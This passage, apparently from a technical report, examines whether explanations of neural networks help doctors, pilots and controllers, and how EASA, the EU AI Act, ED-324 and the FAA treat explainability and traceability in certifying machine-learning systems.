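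An explanation can also lead people to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant tumour that the AI identified correctly. Seven of eight doctors thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of a benign lesion. This is a single case chosen as an example, but it shows that people may judge an output by whether the explanation matches their own reasoning. They may then reject correct outputs that the network reached by different reasoning, and accept wrong outputs whose explanations look sensible.

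Researchers also need to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. In a study that Ud Din's team rated as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons interpreted brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The additional gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant. Without the answer-only condition, the heatmap would have appeared to cause an improvement that came almost entirely from the answer.

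### When explanations helped

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% with an AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when an explanation was added. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half harmless moles, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with the explanation as well. The explanation named a visual characteristic that dermatologists themselves use and marked where it appeared.

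The gain amounts to about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist, out of 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, on images they had already diagnosed, so practice may account for part of the gain. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

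An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant improvement. Its participants saw every explanation the network produced, including ones with low confidence, while participants in the new study saw only the most confident. The earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust, and they used a less accurate AI. Any of these differences could explain the better result, but other research supports showing less. One study in Ud Din's review found that more detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses were harder for its 28 clinicians to understand and made their diagnoses less accurate.

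The form of the explanation also matters. In *GANterfactual*, people without medical training predicted a pneumonia detector's answers much better after seeing X-rays altered to change its answer than after seeing LIME or LRP heatmaps. An altered X-ray shows what would have to be different for the answer to change, information that the fox heatmaps lacked. The two studies in Ud Din's review that found a safety benefit both used explanations designed to discourage automatic agreement, and one did this by presenting contrasting arguments.

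Explanations can be useful without increasing trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians trusted the system slightly less when it showed how much each feature contributed than when it showed a conventional clinical score.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots used a tablet that helped them choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. It listed nearby airports with information such as weather and remaining fuel. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

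- One group had only the list.
- One group also got recommended airports, with yellow and red highlights for criteria that an airport barely met or failed.
- One group got highlights throughout the flight but no recommendations.
- One group got highlights throughout the flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the system recommended nearby Hanover without accounting for the many other aircraft that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the basic list. Four of eight did so with highlights alone and three of eight with the combination, but neither difference from the basic list was statistically significant.

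The highlights correctly showed how the system had rated each criterion, but they could not draw attention to a criterion the system lacked. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, but this evidently wasn't enough. The only two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves. Correct highlights could also mislead. Many pilots found it hard to ignore the red marking on slightly wet runways, although they knew the runways were safe.

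Afterwards, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. A list of what the system considers is closer to a requirement than to a heatmap. Only three pilots wanted to know why it had recommended a particular airport, which is the question most explanation methods try to answer.

After an engine failure, all three groups of pilots with AI support decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than the group with only the list, though the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone.

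Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two automated agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision. This allowed the controllers to diagnose a fault in one agent, which treated a faster aircraft as at risk of catching up with a slower one although the difference was only 12 knots. The controllers did not always trust the agents when they understood them. They distrusted behaviour that was safe but fell short of professional standards, and became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake. The findings are preliminary, and the study had no comparison group.

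Neither study involved a neural network. The pilots' system used a hand-tuned scoring formula, and the controllers' agents used rules and optimisation, so the designers could take the explanations directly from the calculations. Users of a neural network would face the same difficulties and would also have to worry about whether the explanations were faithful.

### Replacing the person with a language model

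Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly give the explanations to a language model and ask it to predict the network's answers. The usual score is:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Some evidence supports using language models in place of human annotators. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) reports that a language model's judgements agreed significantly with those of human annotators. But agreement on one task doesn't guarantee that the model uses explanations as a person would.

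Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can score highly at predicting a text classifier's answers while hardly using the explanations. The models had to predict, for example, which profession a classifier would assign to a biography. The team chose the test texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which means that a model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, models that received only the names of the possible answers scored above 70%, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only a little.

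Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" is meant to prevent this, but the explanation that then scored best only revealed which profession each label stood for, and contained nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, testing more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several language models.

A stricter test runs the system to check predictions made from explanations of its behaviour. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* with programs that had learned to play a survival game. A language model read an explanation of a program's behaviour, changed the situation in the game, and used the explanation to predict the program's next action. The researchers then ran the program in the changed situation. Explanations written by an ordinary language model scored 0.99 for fluency,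 but 14% of the predictions based on them were correct. When the explaining system first tested its own claims on the program, the figure rose to 46%.

This kind of test can expose a false explanation with little effort, because it checks the explanation against the program's behaviour rather than relying on the language model's opinion. A developer could use it to discard bad explanations before recruiting pilots. It can't show whether a pilot would notice the important part of an explanation, understand it in time, or trust it too much. Over-reliance in particular depends on who uses the system, so a different reader may not show it.

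### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Test conditions often differ from working conditions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and were less accurate than the researchers had expected. Ud Din's review includes one study in which 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

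In many experiments, participants also see far more errors than a certified system would make. On two of the tasks in Colin's study, they saw a network that was wrong about half the time. A pilot might see thousands of correct outputs before the first dangerous one, and may have stopped reading the explanations by then. A 90-minute session, like those in Zhang's study, is too short to test for this.

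A study this small cannot establish that dangerous mistakes are rare. Even if all 32 pilots had rejected Hanover, the true rate of over-reliance in that scenario could have been as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. The study also tested pilots individually, whereas an airliner's two pilots can question each other's decisions.

Workload can also affect whether explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that users found very reassuring. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, another review, reports that several explanations at once can add to mental effort. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a system that offers a step-by-step replay of its decisions for training and validation, but considers that much detail an unnecessary burden during routine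 work. An accident investigator would have time to study such a replay, but none of these experiments tested whether explanations lead investigators to the right cause.

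## What certification standards and laws ask for

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, published in March 2024, gives guidance on the explanations that should come with a neural network used in aviation. Its two chapters on explainability contain 19 objectives. These cover what an explanation should contain, who needs it and when, but they set no minimum score for explanations.

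Until formal rules exist, the paper shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect. It is not law, but EASA can apply it to an individual project. Many of its objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how an applicant could meet them.

EASA requires applicants to carry out learning assurance before they turn to explanations. Learning assurance is a set of planned activities, covering data, training and verification, meant to show that a trained model meets its requirements. Without the confidence this provides, EASA writes, "AI explainability is impractical". An explanation can therefore add to the evidence from testing but can't replace it. EASA also acknowledges that learning assurance may leave the inner design of a complex model unclear, which explanations are meant to help with.

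### Explanations for engineers, assessors and investigators

The first nine objectives concern people who develop, certify or investigate a system. The table lists them in paraphrase, with invented examples for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The operational design domain in EXP-05 is the set of conditions under which the system is specified to work.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example |
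|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | Training engineers, assessors, accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs | Engineers need to know whether the network relies on clouds |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet these needs | Heatmaps of individual images |
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in an output | "Aircraft, 93%" |
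| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | A warning that it is darker than the specified minimum |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | A warning that a reported position has jumped implausibly |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within the specified limits | A warning that confidence has fallen below 80% |
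| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data | A log of all three kinds of warning |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Images and outputs from the minutes before a near miss |

Only EXP-01 to EXP-03 deal with explanations in the sense used so far. The other six deal with confidence figures, warnings and recordings, so an applicant could do much of what EASA calls explainability without producing any heatmaps.

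Explanations under EXP-02 should support at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the trained model, and avoiding unintended behaviours. Attributions are a natural choice for the first. They can also help detect bias, but experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this works mainly when engineers already know what to look for.

Detecting unintended behaviour is the most difficult of these goals, because an explanation covers only the outputs or parts of the network that somebody has examined. In conventional software, tracing code to requirements helps by revealing functions that match no requirement. EASA names no explanation method that does this for a neural network.

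For EXP-03, EASA refers applicants to *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean on their joint project. Daedalean develops vision systems for aircraft. To explain a whole image network, the suggested methods include visualising its filters and finding the inputs that most strongly activate a part of it. For single outputs, the methods include heatmaps and local approximation, the approach LIME uses.

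EASA calls these suggestions illustrative and expects them to change. The experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues justifies that caution, because it suggests that an applicant could document images that strongly activate a unit under EXP-03 and still know little about what the unit does in ordinary scenes.

The guidance on recording under EXP-09 is far more specific. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue until the system stops. The data should let analysts establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour and reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs. For accident investigations, an airborne system also needs a crashworthy memory that keeps its data for a long time without power.

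These requirements don't cover faithfulness, but they would let an investigator test an explanation later. With the recorded inputs and the same version of the network, the investigator could rerun the network, change parts of an image and see whether the output changes.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

The other ten objectives concern end users. How much explanation these users need depends on how EASA classifies the system, which depends on how the system and the user share the work.

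| Level | Role of the system | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information people have | A cockpit display that detects other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules for interfaces |
| 1B | Helps people decide | An assistant that suggests the best diversion | Enough to use the output in a decision |
| 2A | Performs tasks under a fixed division of work | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate with the system |
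| 2B | Works jointly with a person and can share strategies | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate over a common goal |
| 3A | Acts on its own, but a person can override it | Several drones supervised by one person | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Acts with no end user | A fully autonomous flight | None |

Many explanation metrics were developed for image classifiers and detectors. If such a network only improves a traffic display, it belongs to EASA's Level 1A and needs no special explanation for the pilot. A fully autonomous aircraft needs none either, because it has no pilot. The explainability objectives for engineers and investigators apply at every level, and EASA expects their strictness to depend mainly on how serious a failure would be.

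From Level 1B upwards, EASA proposes five attributes by which to assess an explanation in practice:

- Understandability means that the explanation is clear and unambiguous (EXP-11).
- Relevance means that users can judge from the explanation whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12).
- Level of abstraction is the amount of detail, which should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system (EXP-13 and EXP-14).
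- Timeliness means that the explanation arrives when the user needs it (EXP-15 and EXP-16).
- Validity is the subject of EXP-17, which asks the applicant to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation".

Under EXP-10, the applicant should establish which outputs need an explanation. EXP-18 and EXP-19 concern training users to respond to the monitoring, and warning them in time about unsafe operating conditions.

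EASA's suggestions for a relevant explanation include the system's goal, its training context, the steps or weights behind a decision, any trade-offs, its data sources and the parts of the situation it considered. Of these, only the weights resemble an attribution. The list is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' study of the diversion assistant, a Level 1B system, in which far more pilots asked what the system considered than why it had recommended an airport.

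Providing this information does not guarantee that an explanation is relevant in EASA's sense. Zhang's team had told the pilots which information the assistant used, but most of those who received only recommendations still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. EXP-12 depends on what users can do with an explanation, so a test like this is the right way to check whether it is met, but EASA does not specify how many pilots would have to notice the problem.

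The timing of an explanation also involves compromises. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to inform the crew beforehand, because the gear affects how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. EASA also treats pilot training as a form of advance explanation, since pilots who know how a system works can often interpret its actions. Metrics computed from a network, an input and an attribution cannot reflect these circumstances.

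Of the five attributes, validity is the closest to faithfulness and the only one for which EASA gives no means of compliance. An applicant with a deletion or infidelity score would have to submit it as evidence of validity, without guidance on which metric, baseline or threshold to use.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) shows one way to fill this gap. It sets out an assurance case for a simulator in which AI agents control traffic. One of its claims is that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity. The plans appear as strips, a format controllers use for planning, and human assessors judge them the same way they judge a trainee's planning. According to the framework, these assessments also cover the validity called for in EXP-17.

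This approach suits an agent that makes explicit plans, because anyone can compare a plan with the instructions the agent later gives. It would be less useful for a heatmap of a single image, since the assessors would have no later action to compare it with.

### European rules in preparation

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says they respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It plans a second proposal to connect these general specifications to existing rules for particular areas of aviation, including air taxis, aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences and aerodromes.

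According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone regulation site 120magl, EASA's proposal includes operational explainability in its specification for human-centred design. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems that could fail catastrophically or that keep learning in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that it is initially limiting how critical an AI system may be, and says that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators. The proposal therefore calls for numbers, but they measure how well the system works rather than how explainable it is.

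EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA, it extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap.

EASA (2026) summarised its approach in a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference of civil aviation authorities in September. It says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and concedes that requirements passed down from one level to the next may not fully describe a model's behaviour. It also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Explanations appear only in the question about the human role, alongside alerts, override and training. The questions about assurance cover the data, the level of performance,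 and whether the model is robust and copes with new inputs.

The same paper affects metrics that use AI. EASA wants an AI-based tool to go through qualification, a check that users can depend on it, if a safety-related activity relies on its output and nobody verifies that output independently. If one language model wrote descriptions of neurons for a safety case and another scored them, the applicant would probably have to qualify both models or have people check their output.

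Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show EASA moving over-reliance on AI from its ethics objectives to its human factors objectives. This seems sensible, because over-reliance is a safety problem as well as an ethical one.

### The Artificial Intelligence Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally. The provider must also supply instructions that describe, where applicable, the system's ability to give information relevant to explaining its output.

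The article requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but it names no metric for explanations. A provider could offer an explanation score as evidence that deployers can interpret the output, but would then have to show that people interpret the output better when given explanations with higher scores. The studies in the previous section give little support for that.

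These obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Article 13 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take the article's requirements into account when it makes rules under existing aviation and vehicle laws. EASA's proposal is meant to do this for aviation.

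### The draft aviation standard

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the US standards body SAE International is preparing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, as a companion to DO-178C for machine learning. The two bodies' presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft.

According to the presentation, machine learning makes traceability a problem because a machine produces the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs", and people cannot directly understand a complex model. The committee's solution is to place the model and its data processing inside a "machine learning constituent", which engineers treat as one unit for assurance. Requirements apply to this unit, and the solution does not depend on making the weights understandable. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, with thresholds for performance and acceptable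 error.

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. Developers must first assess the hazards as usual, and they can't use the standard if the assessment calls for an assurance level above C, the middle of the five levels. This rules out the hypothetical runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues assigned to level A. The standard also leaves out human factors, which a separate subgroup is working on, so it will give applicants little help with EASA's objectives on explanations for pilots.

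Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on human factors has the same target date, and supporting information and use cases are planned by the end of June 2027.

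Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried about the timetable and wanted the draft's contents to reflect experience from a broad range of projects. They also report that the FAA thought the draft focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product.

### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA's 2024 roadmap notes that machine learning systems gain their capabilities by learning, which creates a new challenge for safety assurance. In a research plan on certifying AI for the US airspace system, the FAA also includes "explainability" among the qualities that existing practices do not properly address. In discussions with industry, however, it has concentrated on a list of properties that engineers can measure on the trained model, and explainability is not one of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe six:

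- Precision measures how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data.
- Behaviour covers what the model does inside its operational design domain, which counts as intended, and outside it, which counts as unintended.
- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error in use.
- Level of confidence is a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- Sensitivity is the change in the output when an input changes.
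- Data completeness means that the data covers all valid input values.

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements in these terms and then show that the deployed system meets them. For example, an assessor could check a requirement that changing one input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. In the toy network from the first section, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the first output from 6 to 6.4, so the network meets this requirement at that point.

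Sensitivity is closely related to gradient attributions, but an applicant could measure it directly without calling the result an explanation. The applicant also wouldn't need a faithfulness score, because the requirement concerns the network's reaction, not a heatmap of it.

The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than is usual for software. Suppose a network detects pedestrians by the pavement around them, and this works throughout the specified domain. Under the FAA's definition, the network has no unintended behaviour there. A software engineer looking for functions that nobody asked for would probably disagree, and EASA's goals for explanations seem closer to the engineer's view.

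The FAA has agreed on a way to certify one network, the Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results against the requirements. The method covers this network's use under several existing equipment approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no explanation score among the evidence.

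The case was easy because the function is at level D, the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and engineers can check the network against the conventional algorithm it replaces. It shows that an applicant can do without explanation metrics for a minor function, but engineers would have no such algorithm to check a network that detects obstacles against.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also interpret one principle in the FAA's roadmap, that people should not personify AI, as a demand for traceability. Under this reading, applicants will have to show that AI decisions trace to requirements and that people can either understand or oversee them. Oversight without understanding would meet the second condition. For example, a pilot can oversee an altitude recommendation without knowing how the network produced it.

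### Cars and general standards

For cars, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It adapts the approach of ISO 26262 to AI and covers safety requirements, data, testing, monitoring in operation, and the safety argument built from the evidence. A developer could include an explanation score in that argument, but would have to justify how the score supports a particular safety requirement.

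ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, covers explainability in general and is not specific to safety or any industry. It describes approaches and methods for meeting the different explainability aims of developers, users, regulators and others. Like EASA's EXP-01 and EXP-02, it begins with who needs an explanation and why.

### The metrics against the requirements

EASA does not assign metrics to its objectives. The pairings in the table are based on what each family of metrics computes, and the last column is based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

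| Metric family | Objective it could support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, such as deletion and infidelity | EXP-17, validity; EXP-02, link between input and output | An agreed baseline, a pass mark, and validation on networks whose correct explanation is known |
| Robustness of explanations | EXP-17, validity | A way to tell an unstable explanation from an unstable network |
| Complexity, such as entropy and sparseness | EXP-13, level of abstraction | Evidence that users find better-scoring explanations easier, and any account of their task |
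| Localisation | EXP-02, detection of bias | A way to tell a bad explanation from a biased network, and a justified outline of where the network should look |
| Axiomatic checks | EXP-17, validity | A reason to trust an explanation that passes, since false ones can pass too |
| Randomisation | EXP-03, choice of method | A test that uninformative explanations cannot pass |
| Descriptions of neurons and other parts | EXP-03, explanation of the whole model | Proof that the descriptions are complete and that the parts cause the behaviour |
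| Circuits and causal variables | EXP-02, absence of unintended behaviours | Coverage of untested inputs, and examples from safety-critical networks |
| Neuron activity patterns | EXP-05, monitoring of inputs | A way to detect errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Scenario coverage | Data requirements in learning assurance | Any connection to what the network has learned |
| Tests with users | EXP-11 and EXP-12, understandability and relevance | Enough professional participants, realistic error rates, and a pass mark |

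Explainability metrics have no pass mark partly because their scores haven't been linked to hazards. Suppose a safety assessment concludes that a network must miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. Engineers can turn this directly into a limit on the error rate, but not into a limit on the deletion score, because nobody knows whether networks whose heatmaps score 0.2 miss fewer pedestrians than those whose heatmaps score 0.3.

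Researchers could test whether explanation scores predict dangerous errors by training many networks for the same task, scoring their explanations under fixed settings, and counting the dangerous errors on new data. An assessor would have a reason to ask for the scores if they predicted errors that ordinary testing had missed, but the applicant could leave them out if they predicted only errors that testing had already found. The weak results for neuron coverage are a reason not to assume that explanation scores would predict the missed errors.

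A pass mark would also need protection against manipulation. A threshold of 0.2 on the deletion metric means little unless the rules also fix the baseline, the patch size and the set of images. The evidence needed to choose these settings does not yet exist.

EASA asks for numbers where the methods are better developed. Objective LM-04 of its learning assurance, for example, calls for quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. MLEAP, a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, studied practical ways to assess this, as well as data completeness and robustness. EASA may have set no numbers for explanations more because of the state of the research than because it opposes measuring them.

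### The case for metrics as evidence

Metrics can at least prevent some poor judgements. A randomisation test can show that a convincing heatmap does not depend on the network. A recorded procedure also lets another team repeat the evaluation, which isn't possible if an engineer only judged that a heatmap looked reasonable.

In *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2022) wrote that to be useful under the Act, which was then a draft, a metric should focus on risk, work with any kind of AI model, take the user's goal into account, and be intelligible and accessible to the people who rely on it.

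Deletion meets only some of the requirements on this list. It can score an attribution for almost any model, but the score is the same whether the reader is a pilot with ten seconds to decide or an investigator with a year. The score also doesn't reflect whether the output concerns a pedestrian or a parked bicycle, and its meaning depends on a baseline that most readers would not know about.

A test with users can come closer to what certification requires. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the share of pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover relates to a specific risk and task. It is easy to understand, and an authority could set a limit for it. However, testing enough pilots is expensive, and the result may not apply to a different display or emergency.

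Tambon and colleagues count explainability as part of certification in their research review, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021). They would judge explanations by whether they help people debug a model. For example, engineers could plant 20 faults in copies of a network. If one team found 14 of them with heatmaps and an equally skilled team found 9 without, the heatmaps would seem to have helped.

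Such a score would be more useful for developing a network than for its final approval. Finding the extra five faults is a benefit whatever the heatmaps' deletion score, but those faults were planted, and the heatmaps might still not reveal a fault that nobody had thought to plant. The experiment would also have to separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the model's answers, as some medical studies did.

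How to measure explainability was also an open question for the DEEL project, a French research programme. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its 2021 white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, was one of the sources for ED-324. Regulators have since specified more precisely who needs explanations and when, but not how to score them.

### The case for relying on tested behaviour

An opponent of explanation metrics can argue that passengers need the network to give the right output, and that a faithful heatmap does not make them safer. On this view, a regulator does not need an explanation if tests show that the network meets its requirements throughout its operational design domain, and a good explanation does not make a failing network acceptable. The committee behind ED-324 comes close to this position when it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance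 at thresholds and error acceptance".

This argument is strongest where testers can collect enough representative examples. To support the limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters with 95% confidence, they need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. In general, the number of tests without a failure is:

n ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate

A well-equipped company could collect 30,000 encounters. For the most serious failures in aviation, the usual target is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 34 years to complete those hours. If engineers retrained the network during that time, much of the evidence might no longer apply.

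Conventional software has the same problem, which is one reason certifiers also examine its requirements, code and traces. A network lacks much of that evidence. The draft standard's limit at level C is therefore consistent with its reliance on performance, because failures at that level are less severe and the targets are easier to verify by testing.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a watermark appears on most pedestrian photographs in both the training and the test data, a network that relies on the watermark will pass the tests. More photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem. The FAA's requirement for complete data addresses this only if engineers realise that watermarks matter and vary them in the data. An explanation could reveal a dependence they had not considered, which is the best argument for using explanations alongside tests.

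The evidence for this benefit is limited, since explanations have often failed to reveal shortcuts that nobody was looking for. When an explanation does raise a suspicion, engineers can test it by removing the watermark and measuring accuracy again. The result is stronger evidence than any score for the explanation and is easier to connect to a requirement.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls interpretability and traceability essential throughout a system's life, according to Halldale's article. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, even if they perform well. This requirement would exclude most deep networks if applied strictly to every weight, but if applied to the constituent as a whole, it would allow a network whose operating limits, data and tested behaviour are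 all on record. EASA takes an intermediate position. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where engineers can't fully understand a model's internal logic.

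## Attempts to trace requirements into a network

A trace connects two named items, such as REQ_123 and f_1456, but an explanation score makes no such connection. For example, an average deletion score of 0.2 for a pedestrian detector's heatmaps summarises how the network and its heatmaps behaved on some images. Deleting half the requirements wouldn't change the score, and the score doesn't identify any particular part of the network. A developer could link the score to a requirement, but that link would be the trace, and the score would be only one of the two items it connects.

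Borg writes that a requirement could trace to the model, its architecture or the code that calls the machine learning library, as well as to the weights and training examples. He suspects that a safety case may need several of these, because safety evidence is usually meant to be exhaustive.

### Tracing data and decisions

Programmers write conventional code from low-level requirements. For a neural network, Aravantinos and Diehl replace these requirements with the training data, the architecture and what they call the learning configuration, because training software produces the network from these three. The learning configuration includes the loss function, the training settings, the random seeds and the software and hardware versions. Together with the data and the architecture, it should determine the trained network uniquely.

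| Conventional artefact | Replacement for a network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Code for running the network, and the weight values |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data |
| Low-level tests | None |

Some of the new links are easy to record, such as which version of the data produced which weights. Teams often lose track of this, so the record is useful. Linking the data to a requirement is much harder. The paper's example is "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". Every picture in the dataset would be urban, so all of them would trace to the same sentence, and the traces wouldn't justify including any particular picture.

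Aravantinos and Diehl insert a "domain coverage model" between the requirement and the data. It divides the urban context into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture traces to a part, and each part to the requirement.

Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 pictures trace to one-way streets, 40 to roundabouts and none to pedestrian zones. The lack of pictures for pedestrian zones shows that somebody forgot to collect them. The 6,000 pictures suggest that "one-way street" is too broad a category to justify each of them. If a picture of a motorway fits no part of the model, either the picture is superfluous or the model is incomplete. The mismatch may also show that the engineers never agreed whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

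The engineers may write or refine this model after collecting the data, as long as everything is consistent at the end. Aravantinos and Diehl do not specify how many pictures per part are too many or too few.

Scenario coverage is the metric in the 2018 catalogue most similar to this scheme, although it isn't an interpretability metric. Both describe only the data, so the traces from the 10,000 pictures would look the same whether or not the network had learned to recognise obstacles.

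The architecture and the learning configuration have no such connection to the requirement. Engineers arrive at them by trial and error. Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing these decisions, arguing that people can understand an engineer's decision even when they can't understand the resulting weights. They would trace each version of the network to its predecessor and to the metric value the predecessor achieved, so that an assessor can check that the new version is better.

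For example, version 12 of a detector might classify 91.8% of 1,000 validation pictures correctly. An engineer adds a layer, and version 13 reaches 92.3%. The record for version 13 would refer to version 12 and its score of 91.8%. However, the improvement is only five pictures and could easily be due to chance. After many such steps, part of the apparent progress may be luck with these particular pictures, so the final assessment needs separate test data.

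In this scheme, engineers use a metric value as a target artefact for tracing. The metric can be as simple as accuracy, or it can penalise dangerous errors more heavily. Each project should have only one metric, and if the engineers change it, they must recheck the whole chain of versions. An explanation score could in principle serve as the metric, but the scheme doesn't need one. A chain of versions with improving deletion scores would be a poor justification for a pedestrian detector, because the detector could become less accurate as the scores improved.

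### Admitted limits and the reviewers' objection

A developer can cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming that it was the first attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl consider requiring every project to start from a catalogue of simple, authorised networks, but a developer could still hide the steps in between. They also consider limiting each step, for instance to one added layer, but this might be too strict because some designs perform well only after several layers are added.

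The scheme excludes several common situations. It requires a fixed dataset, although companies developing automated cars collect data continuously. It also doesn't cover a network first trained for another task and then adapted, because the early steps have no connection to the final requirement. Many image networks start this way, including the one checked against written concepts in a study described below. Suppliers may also refuse to share a version history that reveals how they work.

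The three reviewers at SAFECOMP disagreed about the proposal's value. One thought it could lead to useful discussions. Another called the version traces an "excellent combination of design and testing traceability", but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The third found the model very similar to existing descriptions of operating conditions and complained that the paper spent only about half a page on each of its main ideas.

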